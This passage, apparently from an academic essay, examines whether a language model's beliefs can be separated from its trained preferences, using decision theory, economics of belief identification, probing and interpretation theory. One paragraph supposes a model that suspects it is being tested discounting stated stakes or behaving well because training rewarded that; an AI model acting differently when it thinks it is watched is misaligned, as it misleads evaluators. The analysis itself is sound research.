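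The positive results exclude such planners by assumption. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent pursues the goals it is given and rarely falls far short of them. Cao and colleagues, like Rolland and colleagues, assume a softmax planner with a known positive β. If β could also be negative, reversing the signs of both β and the reward would fit the behaviour equally well in every environment.

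Of these assumptions, competence is fairly modest, since anyone can measure how often an agent reaches the goals it is given. Assuming a softmax planner is harder to defend, because real training may stop before the optimum.

### Evidence that changes beliefs but not tastes

Economists have a similar problem when they study discrimination. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a hiring manager who rejects a minority applicant. The manager may believe the applicant is unqualified, or may dislike working with minorities. More information about applicants, such as job test results, should change the manager's beliefs without changing this dislike, an assumption called an exclusion restriction.

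Suppose two managers each hire 20% of minority applicants after interviews. A new test then reveals exactly who is qualified, and both managers hire everyone who passes. If the first manager now hires 25% and the second 60%, the first had mostly been rejecting unqualified people, while the second had been rejecting many qualified ones. This suggests that the second manager demanded more proof from minority applicants than the job required.

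In *Bayesian Identification* (2019), the economist Jay Lu turned this idea into a general method. Lu proves that choice frequencies under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other, identify both an agent's beliefs and utilities that vary with the state. One level is enough if the observer already knows how likely each piece of evidence is in each state. The method uses choice frequencies to estimate how often the agent expects to see each piece of evidence, so a manager who sincerely but wrongly thought that few applicants were qualified could look prejudiced.

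Showing a language model evidence and watching its answer change is not enough to separate its beliefs from its preferences. Suppose 80% of old bridges and 20% of newer ones have a maker's plaque. Finding a plaque then multiplies the odds that a bridge is old by four. In the running example, the model gives "yes" twice the probability of "no". If it updates correctly when told that the bridge has a plaque, those odds should rise to 8 to 1.

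The evidence raises the output odds to 8 to 1 under both histories. In the first, it raises the belief odds from 1 to 2 to 2 to 1, and the reward multiplies the result by four. In the second, it raises the belief odds from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1. Because belief and reward combine by multiplication, evidence of any strength leaves the split as undetermined as before.

The histories do differ in the probability the model should assign to a plaque. If we ignore "unsure" and treat the belief part as a credence, the model's credence that the bridge is old is ⅓ in the first history and ⅔ in the second. The probability of a plaque is therefore 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. If a researcher could measure this probability without interference from the reward, they could tell which history is correct. But a model rewarded for calling bridges old might also have learned to report that they have plaques.

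### Beliefs recovered through a proxy

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, deals with this interference by asking about the related fact only after fixing the fact that the agent cares about. In the main example, a man is paralysed by an illness and may or may not recover within a year. His wife would value extra money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery do not reveal how likely she thinks it is. However, he joins a drug trial in which a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. The trial group can serve as a proxy for his recovery if four conditions hold:

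- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which group he was in.
- Learning that he got the placebo would leave her with the belief about his recovery that she held before the trial.
- She accepts that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug.
- She thinks that the drug affects his chance of recovery.

The researcher asks her to bet on the trial group, first on the supposition that he recovers and then on the supposition that he does not. The first condition ensures that these bets reveal her beliefs. Suppose that she puts the probability of his having had the drug at 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he does not. Her overall probability for the drug must be 0.50, so if x is her probability that he recovers,

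0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50

and x is 0.25. This figure includes the chance that he is getting the drug. Her probability that he both recovers and had the placebo is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.50 chance of a placebo gives 0.10, her belief about his recovery without the drug.

Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics. When researchers cannot defend an assumption about the variable they are interested in, they look for another variable for which they can. It is implausible that the wife has no stake in her husband's recovery, but plausible that, once his health is known, she does not care which trial group he was in. Tsakas acknowledges that her bets cannot confirm the first three conditions. They can test the fourth if the first holds.

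The plaque could be a proxy for the age of the bridge. A researcher might tell the model that 40% of such bridges have a plaque, then ask how likely an old bridge is to have one and how likely a newer bridge is. Answers of 0.8 and 0.2 would imply a credence of ⅓ that the bridge is old. Training is unlikely to have rewarded particular answers to these questions, so the first condition is more plausible for them than for the original question.

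The third condition is more doubtful. If the researcher had announced 60% and received the same two answers, the inferred credence would have been ⅔. A coherent agent with a settled view about the bridge would adjust its two answers to fit the announced figure. A language model might give the same standard estimates whatever figure is announced. The inferred credence would then depend on the researcher's figure and not on anything the model believes. The researcher could detect this problem by announcing several figures and checking whether the inferred credence stays the same.

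### Can choices ever be enough?

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) argues that choices alone cannot identify an agent's beliefs about events the agent cannot influence. Its example is a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. If money would be worth less to him after her death, his bets on the operation are as ambiguous as the earlier bets on the bridge's age.

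One remedy, which Baccelli takes from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, is to ask Mr Smith for hypothetical preferences. He compares outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" with "$100 and the operation has failed", along with lotteries over such outcomes with stated probabilities. His own beliefs play no part in these comparisons, so they show how much money is worth to him if the operation succeeds and if it fails. Dividing that value out of his bets leaves his probabilities.

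But nobody could offer Mr Smith a choice between his wife's survival and her death. Baccelli argues that these comparisons are preferences that match no possible choice, and that every complete solution needs preferences of this kind. Even the assumption that money is worth the same in both cases is a claim about hypothetical preferences, so choices alone cannot establish it.

Tsakas's method takes only bets as data, but it also assumes three conditions that bets cannot confirm. So although it looks like a counterexample, it is consistent with Baccelli's claim that some information has to come from elsewhere. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, is more optimistic and argues that the problem has a solution even for agents with no influence over events. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution based on choices, since an observer can always describe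 an extra assumption as part of the method instead of the data.

A language model will readily compare outcomes that nobody could offer it, so hypothetical preferences are easy to collect. But an observer who uses them has to assume that training did not also reward particular answers to such questions.

### An illustration with stakes

The most direct way to look for an exclusion restriction in a language model is to change how much an answer matters. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a prompt states the stakes s of the bridge question, and that stakes multiply the reward but leave the belief part alone. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" are then

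log-odds = b + s·g

where b is the log-odds in the belief part and g is the advantage that the reward gives to "yes" per unit of stakes, divided by β. If the log-odds are 2.0 at s = 1 and 3.5 at s = 2, then g is 1.5 and b is 0.5. In the belief part, "yes" therefore has a probability of 0.62 when "yes" and "no" are the only options. Two prompts have produced a unique split.

Now suppose that mentioning higher stakes also raises the belief part by 0.5 per unit. The belief part is then 0.5 + 0.5s, the reward part is 1.0s, and the totals are still 2.0 and 3.5. Other shifts fit equally well:

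| Shift in the belief part per unit of stakes | Belief part at s = 1 and s = 2 | As probabilities of "yes" | Reward part at s = 1 and s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.62, 0.62 | 1.5, 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0, 1.5 | 0.73, 0.82 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0, 3.5 | 0.88, 0.97 | 0, 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.5, 4.5 | 0.92, 0.99 | −0.5, −1.0 |

In the third row the reward has no effect, and in the last row it favours "no". Testing more levels of stakes would not distinguish the four rows, because they all predict the same straight line. The value at zero stakes is also an unreliable measure of belief, because mentioning stakes could itself change the belief part. If the mention adds 1.0, the belief part without it is −0.5, and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.38.

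The interpretation of the slope also depends on how "stakes" is defined. In the illustration, stakes multiply the model's liking for the answer "yes" itself. If the prompt instead offers a prize for a correct answer, the expected advantage of saying "yes" is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the model's credence that the bridge is old. The slope then depends on both this credence and the value of the prize. With β = 1, a slope of 1.5 implies p = 0.75 if the prize is worth 3 per unit of stakes, and p = 0.625 if it is worth 6. An observer must therefore know how much the model values the prize to infer its credence from the slope, the same problem that arises with Savage's bets.

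### Why prompts break exclusion restrictions

An experimenter who raises a person's stakes with real money can often reasonably assume that the money gives the person no information about the question. Researchers usually raise a language model's stakes by changing the prompt, and the model's whole output distribution depends on the prompt. A sentence saying that a large sum of money depends on the age of a bridge may make the text more likely to involve a legal dispute or a trick question, and so change the forecast of what comes next. Tuning may also have rewarded hedging or extra care in prompts that mention serious consequences. The sentence can therefore change both the belief part and the reward part, and the log-odds show only their total.

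A model that suspects it is being tested may not believe the stated stakes. It might accept the lower stakes but treat the higher stakes, stated as 2, as if they were 1.5. The log-odds of 2.0 and 3.5 would then imply that g is 3 and b is −1, so the belief part would give "yes" a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.62. The suspicion may also change the reward part directly, if training rewarded the model for behaving well in situations that resemble tests. Higher stakes often make a scenario less believable, so the model's suspicion is likely to grow as the researcher raises the stakes.

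Stakes are easier to control when researchers change them during training. Suppose a developer trains two copies of the same checkpoint on the same reward, but with a KL penalty half as heavy for one as for the other. At the optimum, halving the penalty doubles the reward part of the log-odds and leaves the reference part unchanged, so comparing the two models is enough to work out both parts. The developer already knew the reference model, but an outsider with access only to the two tuned models could recover it. However, this reference model is the checkpoint that training started from, and it may not contain the tuned model's beliefs.

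Changing the sampling temperature does not separate beliefs from preferences. Temperature divides all the log-odds by the same number, so it scales the belief part and the reward part together.

### Estimating language models' utilities from choices

Recent experiments estimate utilities and probabilities from what language models choose. The most extensive, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), studied 18 open and five proprietary models using 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each selected pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability.

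They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

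Larger models answered more decisively, and their answers fitted such utilities better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, cycles occurred in less than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these go beyond repeating biases from the training data.

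The results are good evidence that the choices have a stable structure, but weaker evidence that the structure consists of values. If a model always picked the outcome mentioned more often in its training text, its choices would contain no cycles, and its "utilities" would measure frequency. The choices also depend partly on beliefs, because the question is worded in a way that elicits desirability in Jeffrey's sense. A model that prefers to learn that AI systems can own property may like that state of affairs, or may think it a sign of a prosperous future.

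Even averaging over the order of the options involves an assumption about the planner. A model that always answers "A" is scored as indifferent between all outcomes, because its answers in the two orders cancel. This is sensible, since few people would say the model wants whichever option is listed first, but it relies on a judgment about which regularities are preferences and which are errors.

Mazeika and colleagues mainly estimate utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tries to estimate beliefs and utilities together, along with a sensitivity that measures how consistently an agent acts on them. The agent chooses by applying softmax to the options' expected utilities multiplied by this sensitivity, which is the inverse of a temperature. Helzner fixes the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 to remove the usual ambiguity of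 scale.

Helzner first simulated agents with known beliefs and utilities and tried to recover both from their choices. The method recovered the agents' sensitivity to expected utility well but left their beliefs and utilities very uncertain, because choices depend on the two only through expected utility. For example, an option with an expected utility of 0.4 might offer a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, worth 1, or a 0.8 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, and otherwise nothing. Observing the same agent in many different decisions helps somewhat, because the same beliefs and utilities have to fit them all, but the improvement was small at realistic sample sizes.

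Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities depend on the agent's utilities and sensitivity but not on its beliefs, so in principle they identify the utilities. In Helzner's simulations, however, replacing some of the uncertain choices with lottery choices narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1%. An assumption that guarantees a unique answer with unlimited data may therefore make almost no difference in an experiment of ordinary size.

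Helzner also shows that a model can pass a standard statistical check even when the data have not separated beliefs from utilities. The check tests whether the estimated ranges contain the true values as often as they should. The model passed for beliefs and utilities as well as for sensitivity, because even very wide ranges can contain the true values at the expected rate.

Helzner then applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model decided which insurance claims to forward and chose between gambles on urns with partly unknown contents, at several sampling temperatures. The analysis found a structured effect on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task, and did not support one in the other two. Helzner presents this as a demonstration of the method, and it provides little evidence about what either model believed or wanted.

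*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) recommends using a model's choice probabilities directly instead of sampling many choices, and finds that this gives more accurate estimates of how sensitive the model's simulated purchases are to price. The paper calls these probabilities "model belief", but they are the probabilities that the model outputs each choice, and in this application they represent something closer to demand. Using them directly removes sampling error but doesn't help separate the model's beliefs from its preferences.

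A more promising approach compares behaviour across tasks that involve different beliefs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies have estimated aversion to inequality from dictator games, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept. Beliefs about how the recipient will react should not matter in these games. But if the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, a generous offer may reflect fairness or a fear of rejection. The difference in offers between the two games could indicate how much of the generosity comes from beliefs about the recipient.

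That comparison assumes that the model's preferences are the same in both games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences* points out that studies seldom test whether preferences estimated in one task explain behaviour in a strategically different one, and that other researchers doubt whether language models have stable preferences. If a model's preference for equality in the dictator game did not predict its offers in the other game, its beliefs about the recipient might be responsible, or the model might have no general preference for equality, only separate habits for two familiar kinds of prompt.

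## Using internal states and principles of interpretation

Comparing a language model's behaviour across tasks does not show whether a regularity in its answers comes from a belief, a preference or a habit. With an open model, researchers can also read and change its internal states, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. If one internal state represented what the model takes to be true and another represented what it favours, researchers could measure beliefs and preferences separately. They would first need a way to recognise a belief in these numbers.

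### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn to internal states because the usual ways of measuring beliefs fail for language models. An experimenter can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, which gives them a reason to report their real credences. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the network combines with other information to work out its output. Such a state counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions:

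- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about questions whose answers we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, gives rewordings the same value, and also covers combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the network relies on the state to produce its output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

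Requiring accuracy rules out an internal state that only tracks how pleasant an answer sounds, but it doesn't rule out a preference for true answers, because such a preference would favour the same sentences as a belief.

Coherence is more useful for separating belief from preference, provided that researchers test degrees of belief. In the picnic example from decision theory, the probability of "Alder or Buckeye" was 0.75, the sum of the two parks' probabilities, 0.25 and 0.50. Its desirability was 0.33, which lies between the desirabilities of the two parks. A state that stored desirabilities would therefore fail a test of the addition rule for probabilities. But both columns of probabilities in that example obeyed the rule, so passing the test would not show which column was the person's own.

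Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition, since it makes a state useful to the people reading it. A general signal that an answer is good could meet this condition as easily as a belief could. The condition of use has a different problem, because preferences affect outputs too. They also note that true beliefs help both a model that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive, but the two models' outputs will be very different. Researchers who don't know what a model is trying to do therefore can't say how changing one of its beliefs should change its answer.

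### A state that tracks approval

Suppose that tuning on human ratings has given a model an internal state that tracks whether raters would approve of a statement, and that in all the training data the raters approved of true statements and rejected false ones. The state is then perfectly accurate on that data. It is as coherent as the raters, who will usually reject "the bridge is not old" if they approve of "the bridge is old". It works for every subject the raters judged, and the model uses it because tuning rewarded approved answers. The state meets all four conditions, yet it could be the preference part, an estimate of reward.

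Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this kind of problem and give examples of properties that could be mistaken for truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. Tests of accuracy need settled, unambiguous claims, and these properties tend to coincide with truth on such claims.

New data can separate approval from truth only where raters make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of a new set of statements, a state that tracks approval perfectly will still match the truth on the other 95%. Even the misjudged statements are hard to interpret. If raters wrongly approve of "the bridge is old" and the state marks it as true, the model may be representing their approval correctly, or it may have learned a false belief from them.

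The state's role in other tasks is more informative. A model needs the bridge's age to work out which safety rules applied when the bridge was built, and knowing what age raters like to hear does not help. Telling the model that a different audience will rate its answer should change an estimate of approval but not a belief about the bridge. This is again an exclusion restriction, but researchers can now check it against an internal state as well as the final probabilities.

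### Reading and altering internal states

The usual tool for reading a state is a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property of a text from the network's internal numbers without seeing the text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, which is strong evidence that the network contained information about the board.

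Truth has been harder to find in models' internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes by Azaria and Mitchell that classified sentences about common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. The training sentences had no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, and guessing would give about 50%. Some training on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

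A later finding by Bürger and co-authors may explain the failure. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the team found two directions related to truth in the space of internal states. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Suppose the general direction gives +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the other gives the same values for affirmative statements but the opposite values for negated ones. A probe that adds the two classifies affirmative statements perfectly, since it gets +2 for true ones and −2 for false ones, but it gets 0 for every negated statement, true or false.

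Probes show only that a state contains information, so researchers alter the state to test whether the network uses it. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then changed its internal state along the direction they had associated with truth and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. According to Friedman and Duede, such interventions can make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. Marks and Tegmark argue that large enough models have a clear truth direction. A successful intervention is better evidence of a belief than a probe's accuracy, but a state that tracked approved answers would pass the same test, because the requested answer is also the one raters would have approved.

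Recent work has also found states that resemble goals. In circuit-tracing experiments from 2025, researchers replaced parts of a network with simpler components that imitate them, to trace how internal features affect one another. In a task where the model had to end a couplet with a rhyme, they identified features that directly affected the probabilities of the next words. Friedman and Duede discuss an analysis by Williams, who argues that such features meet some but not all of the conditions for an intention. A feature that steers a line of verse towards a rhyme is also very different from a reward for saying "yes" about bridges.

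The usual conditions for a desire also refer to beliefs. In Friedman and Duede's version, a state is a desire for some outcome only if the system tends to act in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. Researchers need a candidate belief before they can test a candidate desire, so they cannot identify desires independently of beliefs even when they examine the network's internal states.

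### What two separable parts would look like

Interventions could still distinguish the two histories of the bridge answer. This example leaves out "unsure" and assumes that one state supplies the belief odds and another supplies the factor by which the reward multiplies them. In the first history, belief odds of 1 to 2 and a factor of 4 give output odds of 2 to 1. In the second, belief odds of 2 to 1 and a factor of 1 give the same output odds. The table shows the probability of "yes" after each intervention.

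| Intervention | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Make the belief state neutral | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reverse the belief state | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Remove the preference state | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Reversing the belief makes "yes" more likely in the first history, because the model had believed the opposite of what it said. No prompt in the earlier sections could distinguish the two histories this way, since both give the same output for every sample.

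These results would show two separable parts only if changing one state left the other's effect on the odds the same. New evidence about the bridge should move the belief state, and a change in what raters reward should move the preference state. The belief state should also affect other tasks that depend on the bridge's age. If it affected only the answers "yes" and "no", it would be hard to distinguish from a habit of choosing one of those words.

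The measurement also depends on which belief state researchers treat as neutral. They might replace the belief state with its average over many bridges. If the model believes that old bridges outnumber others by 2 to 1, this average contributes odds of 2 to 1, and the output odds in the first history become 8 to 1. The researchers would then attribute a factor of 8 to the preference state, when the true factor is 4.

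A network might also have no such parts. Tuning could have changed the weights so that a single computation leads from the question to "yes", with no intermediate state that tracks the bridge's age separately from how good the answer is. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if a model has no state that meets their conditions, attributing beliefs to it is probably not very useful. Elliott's realism similarly implies that no split of such a model is correct. In an intermediate case, a network might track truth in different ways for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

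### Why internal evidence still needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot establish what a state represents without careful observation of how the whole system behaves. Researchers choose a probe's training labels. If they replaced "true" with "widely believed by experts", most labels in a typical dataset would stay the same, and the probe might work about as well. In the Othello research, the results depended heavily on whether the labels described the board by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was.

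Philosophers also distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting without necessarily believing it. A novelist's assistant might accept that a bridge is old throughout a conversation about a story. An accepted claim influences outputs, fits with other claims and can concern any subject, so it could meet conditions meant for beliefs. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation, since beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences does not test whether a state responds to evidence or varies with the stakes.

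This argument seems right about what gives an internal state its meaning. It does not imply that behaviour is enough to determine the split, since the earlier results showed that even the complete policy fits every split. But behavioural and internal evidence can complement each other. In the previous section's stakes example, either the belief part or the preference part could have caused the rise in the log-odds of "yes". If researchers had already found an internal state that responded to evidence about many subjects, they could check whether it changed when the prompt mentioned higher stakes.

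Interventions also produce new behaviour, because they change the network's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the original policy, so the new behaviour is evidence outside its scope. But as with changes of goal or environment, a sceptic could fit a degenerate planner to all the responses together, unless researchers assume that an intervention changed only the belief.

### Lewis and Davidson on interpretation

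Philosophers have asked what could justify assigning beliefs and desires to a system whose physical workings are completely known. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his past and what he would do in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis uses the interpreter only as a device for asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones.

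Lewis takes the constraints from our common-sense theory of persons. He lists six, and two of them bear most directly on beliefs and desires:

- The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as maximising expected utility.
- The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, by the interpreter's own standards.

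If Karl's evidence was misleading, charity requires the interpreter to attribute to him the mistakes that anyone would have made with that evidence. Lewis's refined version requires some common method of learning from evidence that leads roughly to our beliefs given our evidence and to Karl's given his. It also requires some common set of basic values that leads roughly to our desires given our beliefs and to Karl's desires given his beliefs. Lewis prefers to use these two principles to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then to work out what his words mean.

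Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, tries to find beliefs, desires and meanings together. His data are an agent's preferences about which of two sentences should be true, and the interpreter does not yet know what the sentences mean. Patterns in these preferences first identify the agent's words for "not", "and" and "or". Davidson then uses Jeffrey's decision theory to calculate probabilities. If a logical truth has a desirability of zero, the probability of a sentence s is

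P(s) = 1 / [ 1 − U(s) / U(not s) ]

In the picnic example, Alder had a desirability of 1 and "not Alder" had a desirability of about −0.33, so the probability of Alder is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Finally, the interpreter looks at what causes these attitudes. If the agent becomes confident in a sentence whenever it rains, that sentence probably means that it is raining.

Davidson's method inherits the ambiguity of Jeffrey's theory. In the picnic example, the transformed desirabilities, 0.625 and about −0.42, give Alder a probability of 0.40 by the same formula. Davidson considers this loss of uniqueness appropriate, and compares a similar freedom in interpreting speech to the choice between grams and ounces. That comparison makes the ambiguity seem too minor here, because changing units never changes which of two objects is heavier, whereas the transformation makes Alder more likely than Cedar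 when they had been equally likely.

Lewis was more confident that the constraints would largely determine which beliefs and desires to assign. He accepted that different compromises between the constraints could sometimes be equally good. But he took it on faith that if two different assignments both fitted all the known constraints perfectly, there must be other constraints we had not yet found.

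### Charity and the bridge answer

Lewis's two principles give reasons to reject the strangest splits of the running example. (An interpreter has to relax the Rationalization Principle slightly, since a model that samples its answers does not always give the best one.)

| Split | What it attributes to the model | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that ignores a reward of zero | No desires | The model has no reason to answer as it does |
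| A softmax applied to the negative of the reward | A liking for "unsure" above all, which its choices frustrate | Its behaviour defeats its desires |
| Uniform reference | No view about the bridge, and a liking for each answer in proportion to its log-probability | It has ignored its evidence, and the desire has no intelligible point |
| Reference (0.663, 0.331, 0.006), with a reward of 3 for "unsure" | A strong desire to answer "unsure" | Nothing in its evidence or values explains the desire |

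Charity is therefore one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought observers need. It helps less in choosing between sensible splits. Suppose the model's training data would justify any credence from 0.5 to 0.75 that the bridge is old. If we leave out "unsure", the model's output odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "yes". With a credence of 0.5, the reward adds 0.69 to the log-odds of "yes", and with a credence of 0.75 it subtracts 0.41. Both splits give the model a reasonable belief, and either preference could be intelligible, since some users like old bridges and others like new ones, so charity doesn't settle which answer the reward favours.

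Interpreters also need to apply charity carefully when judging whether a model is honest. Another of Lewis's principles holds that people normally say what they believe, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. An interpreter who applied this to a tuned model would initially presume that its "yes" was sincere. But a reward for saying "yes" would be such a reason, so the interpreter has to know about the reward before relying on the principle.

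### Does charity assume a human-like mind?

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity judges beliefs and desires by human standards, which may not suit a language model. Davidson says that the creatures involved in interpretation "must be very much alike". Two people who see the same lion and notice each other's reactions can identify the lion as the thing they are both responding to, but only because they group things in similar ways. He also criticised Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine thinks by questioning it in writing, because written answers do not show how the machine's words are connected with objects in the world.

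The objection is weaker for beliefs than for desires. A language model learns from human writing, and predicting that writing well requires capturing much of what people know. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly connect their accuracy condition with charity, because an interpreter has to begin with questions on which the subject is probably right. This gives some reason to assume that a model's beliefs about common facts resemble ours.

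We have no comparable support for assuming that a language model shares our basic values. A charitable interpreter of the long-winded model that Beigi and colleagues studied might conclude that it wanted to help and believed that readers needed the detail. The simpler explanation is that training rewarded features that made answers long, and most people would not find a desire for those features intelligible. Lewis allows for training that changes a person's basic values, and mentions learning to like raw eel. But once the interpreter makes this allowance for a language model, most of the information about its desires comes from the training record rather than from charity.

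Lewis (1983) later added a complication in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, arguing that what a state represents depends on its usual role in creatures of the same kind. He gives the example of a defective pocket calculator, which still has a number stored in its memory if it is in the state that stores that number in other calculators of the same model.

It is unclear what kind a language model belongs to. If the kind includes the pretrained checkpoint, a state that played the role of a belief there might still be that belief after tuning, even if it now affected the output differently. That would give the checkpoint proposal some support. If the kind includes only running copies of the tuned model, the state's new role is the normal one. Lewis concedes that hard cases may have no definite answer, and that if several schemes of interpretation are equally good, any attitudes they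 assign differently are indeterminate.

### Interpretationism about language models

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it, and assuming it is rational, explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to language models. They count an explanation as good if it is simpler than the alternatives and makes accurate predictions across a wide enough range of circumstances. For example, a person's desire for coffee explains why they buy one far more simply than cell biology does. Gravity already explains why an apple drops, so attributing a desire to fall to the apple adds nothing.

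Lederman and Mahowald's main example is a model's use of a new name. A model asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name might call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The hypothesis that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre explains the story and predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

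This is an argument that a model has such states, but it does not determine which ones. Both histories of the bridge answer explain the output in terms of beliefs and desires, and they make the same predictions about it in all circumstances. An interpretationist could choose the simpler history, but simplicity has the limits that Armstrong and Mindermann described. If simplicity does not settle the matter, interpretationism seems to imply that there is no determinate fact about which history is correct.

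Goldstein and Levinstein consider the same view and regard unstable behaviour as perhaps the most serious problem for attributing beliefs and desires to language models. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers, which makes it hard to see the answers as serving a single goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users without changing its beliefs.

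These replies split the same outputs differently. Suppose the model says "yes" to the bridge question with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.3 under another. If each conversation involves a different agent, the agents may have different credences. If one model is trying to please its users, its credence might be 0.5 in both cases, while the preference part adds 0.41 to the log-odds of "yes" under the first wording and subtracts 0.85 under the second. Any other fixed credence would also fit, with different adjustments. We can test the hypothesis that the model is trying to please its users only if we specify in advance which wordings suggest that the user wants to hear "yes".

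Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence of goals in games. GPT-3, for example, tended to offer more in a bargaining game after it had played the person receiving offers. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, since they make plans, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and an agent without lasting memory starts each session afresh, so it is unclear whether they have enduring desires of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but they expect it to be easier to answer on views that define beliefs by internal representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. Friedman and Duede reply that complete access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding desires.

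### Would calibration reveal a belief?

Calibration might seem to be a constraint that depends less on human standards. A model's credences are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true. Suppose a model gives "yes" twice the probability of "no" on each of 1,000 questions about bridges, and "yes" is correct for 500 of them. If the belief part must be calibrated and treats all the questions alike, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The reward must then have doubled the odds of "yes", so the split is unique.

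This calculation uses facts about bridges to determine what the model believes. A model that overestimated the age of bridges, and so had a credence of 0.67 each time, would produce the same outputs, but the calculation would wrongly attribute to it a credence of 0.5 and a preference for saying "yes". Requiring calibration therefore assumes that the model's beliefs are not overconfident.

Even that stipulation is enough only if we also assume that the belief part gives every question the same credence. If "yes" were correct for 450 questions in the first half and 50 in the second, credences of 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second would also be calibrated. The preference part would then have to favour "no" in the first half and "yes" in the second.

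Calibration can be evidence once researchers have found a candidate belief state in some other way. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest including in the test claims that a model could not know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A state that expressed high confidence in such claims would be a poor candidate for a reasonable credence. Researchers also have to check that the calibration comes from the model rather than the probe, since training a probe to predict truth tends to make its probabilities calibrated whatever the model's own confidence is.

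The explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues gives some reason to expect a pretrained model to be calibrated, rather than just stipulating that it is. But the explanation depends on pressure to reduce prediction loss, which tuning with reinforcement learning removes. If a tuned model's answers are overconfident, its beliefs may have become overconfident too, or they may still be calibrated and the answers overconfident only because tuning rewarded sounding sure. A state that failed a calibration test could therefore still be a belief, just as an overconfident person still has beliefs.
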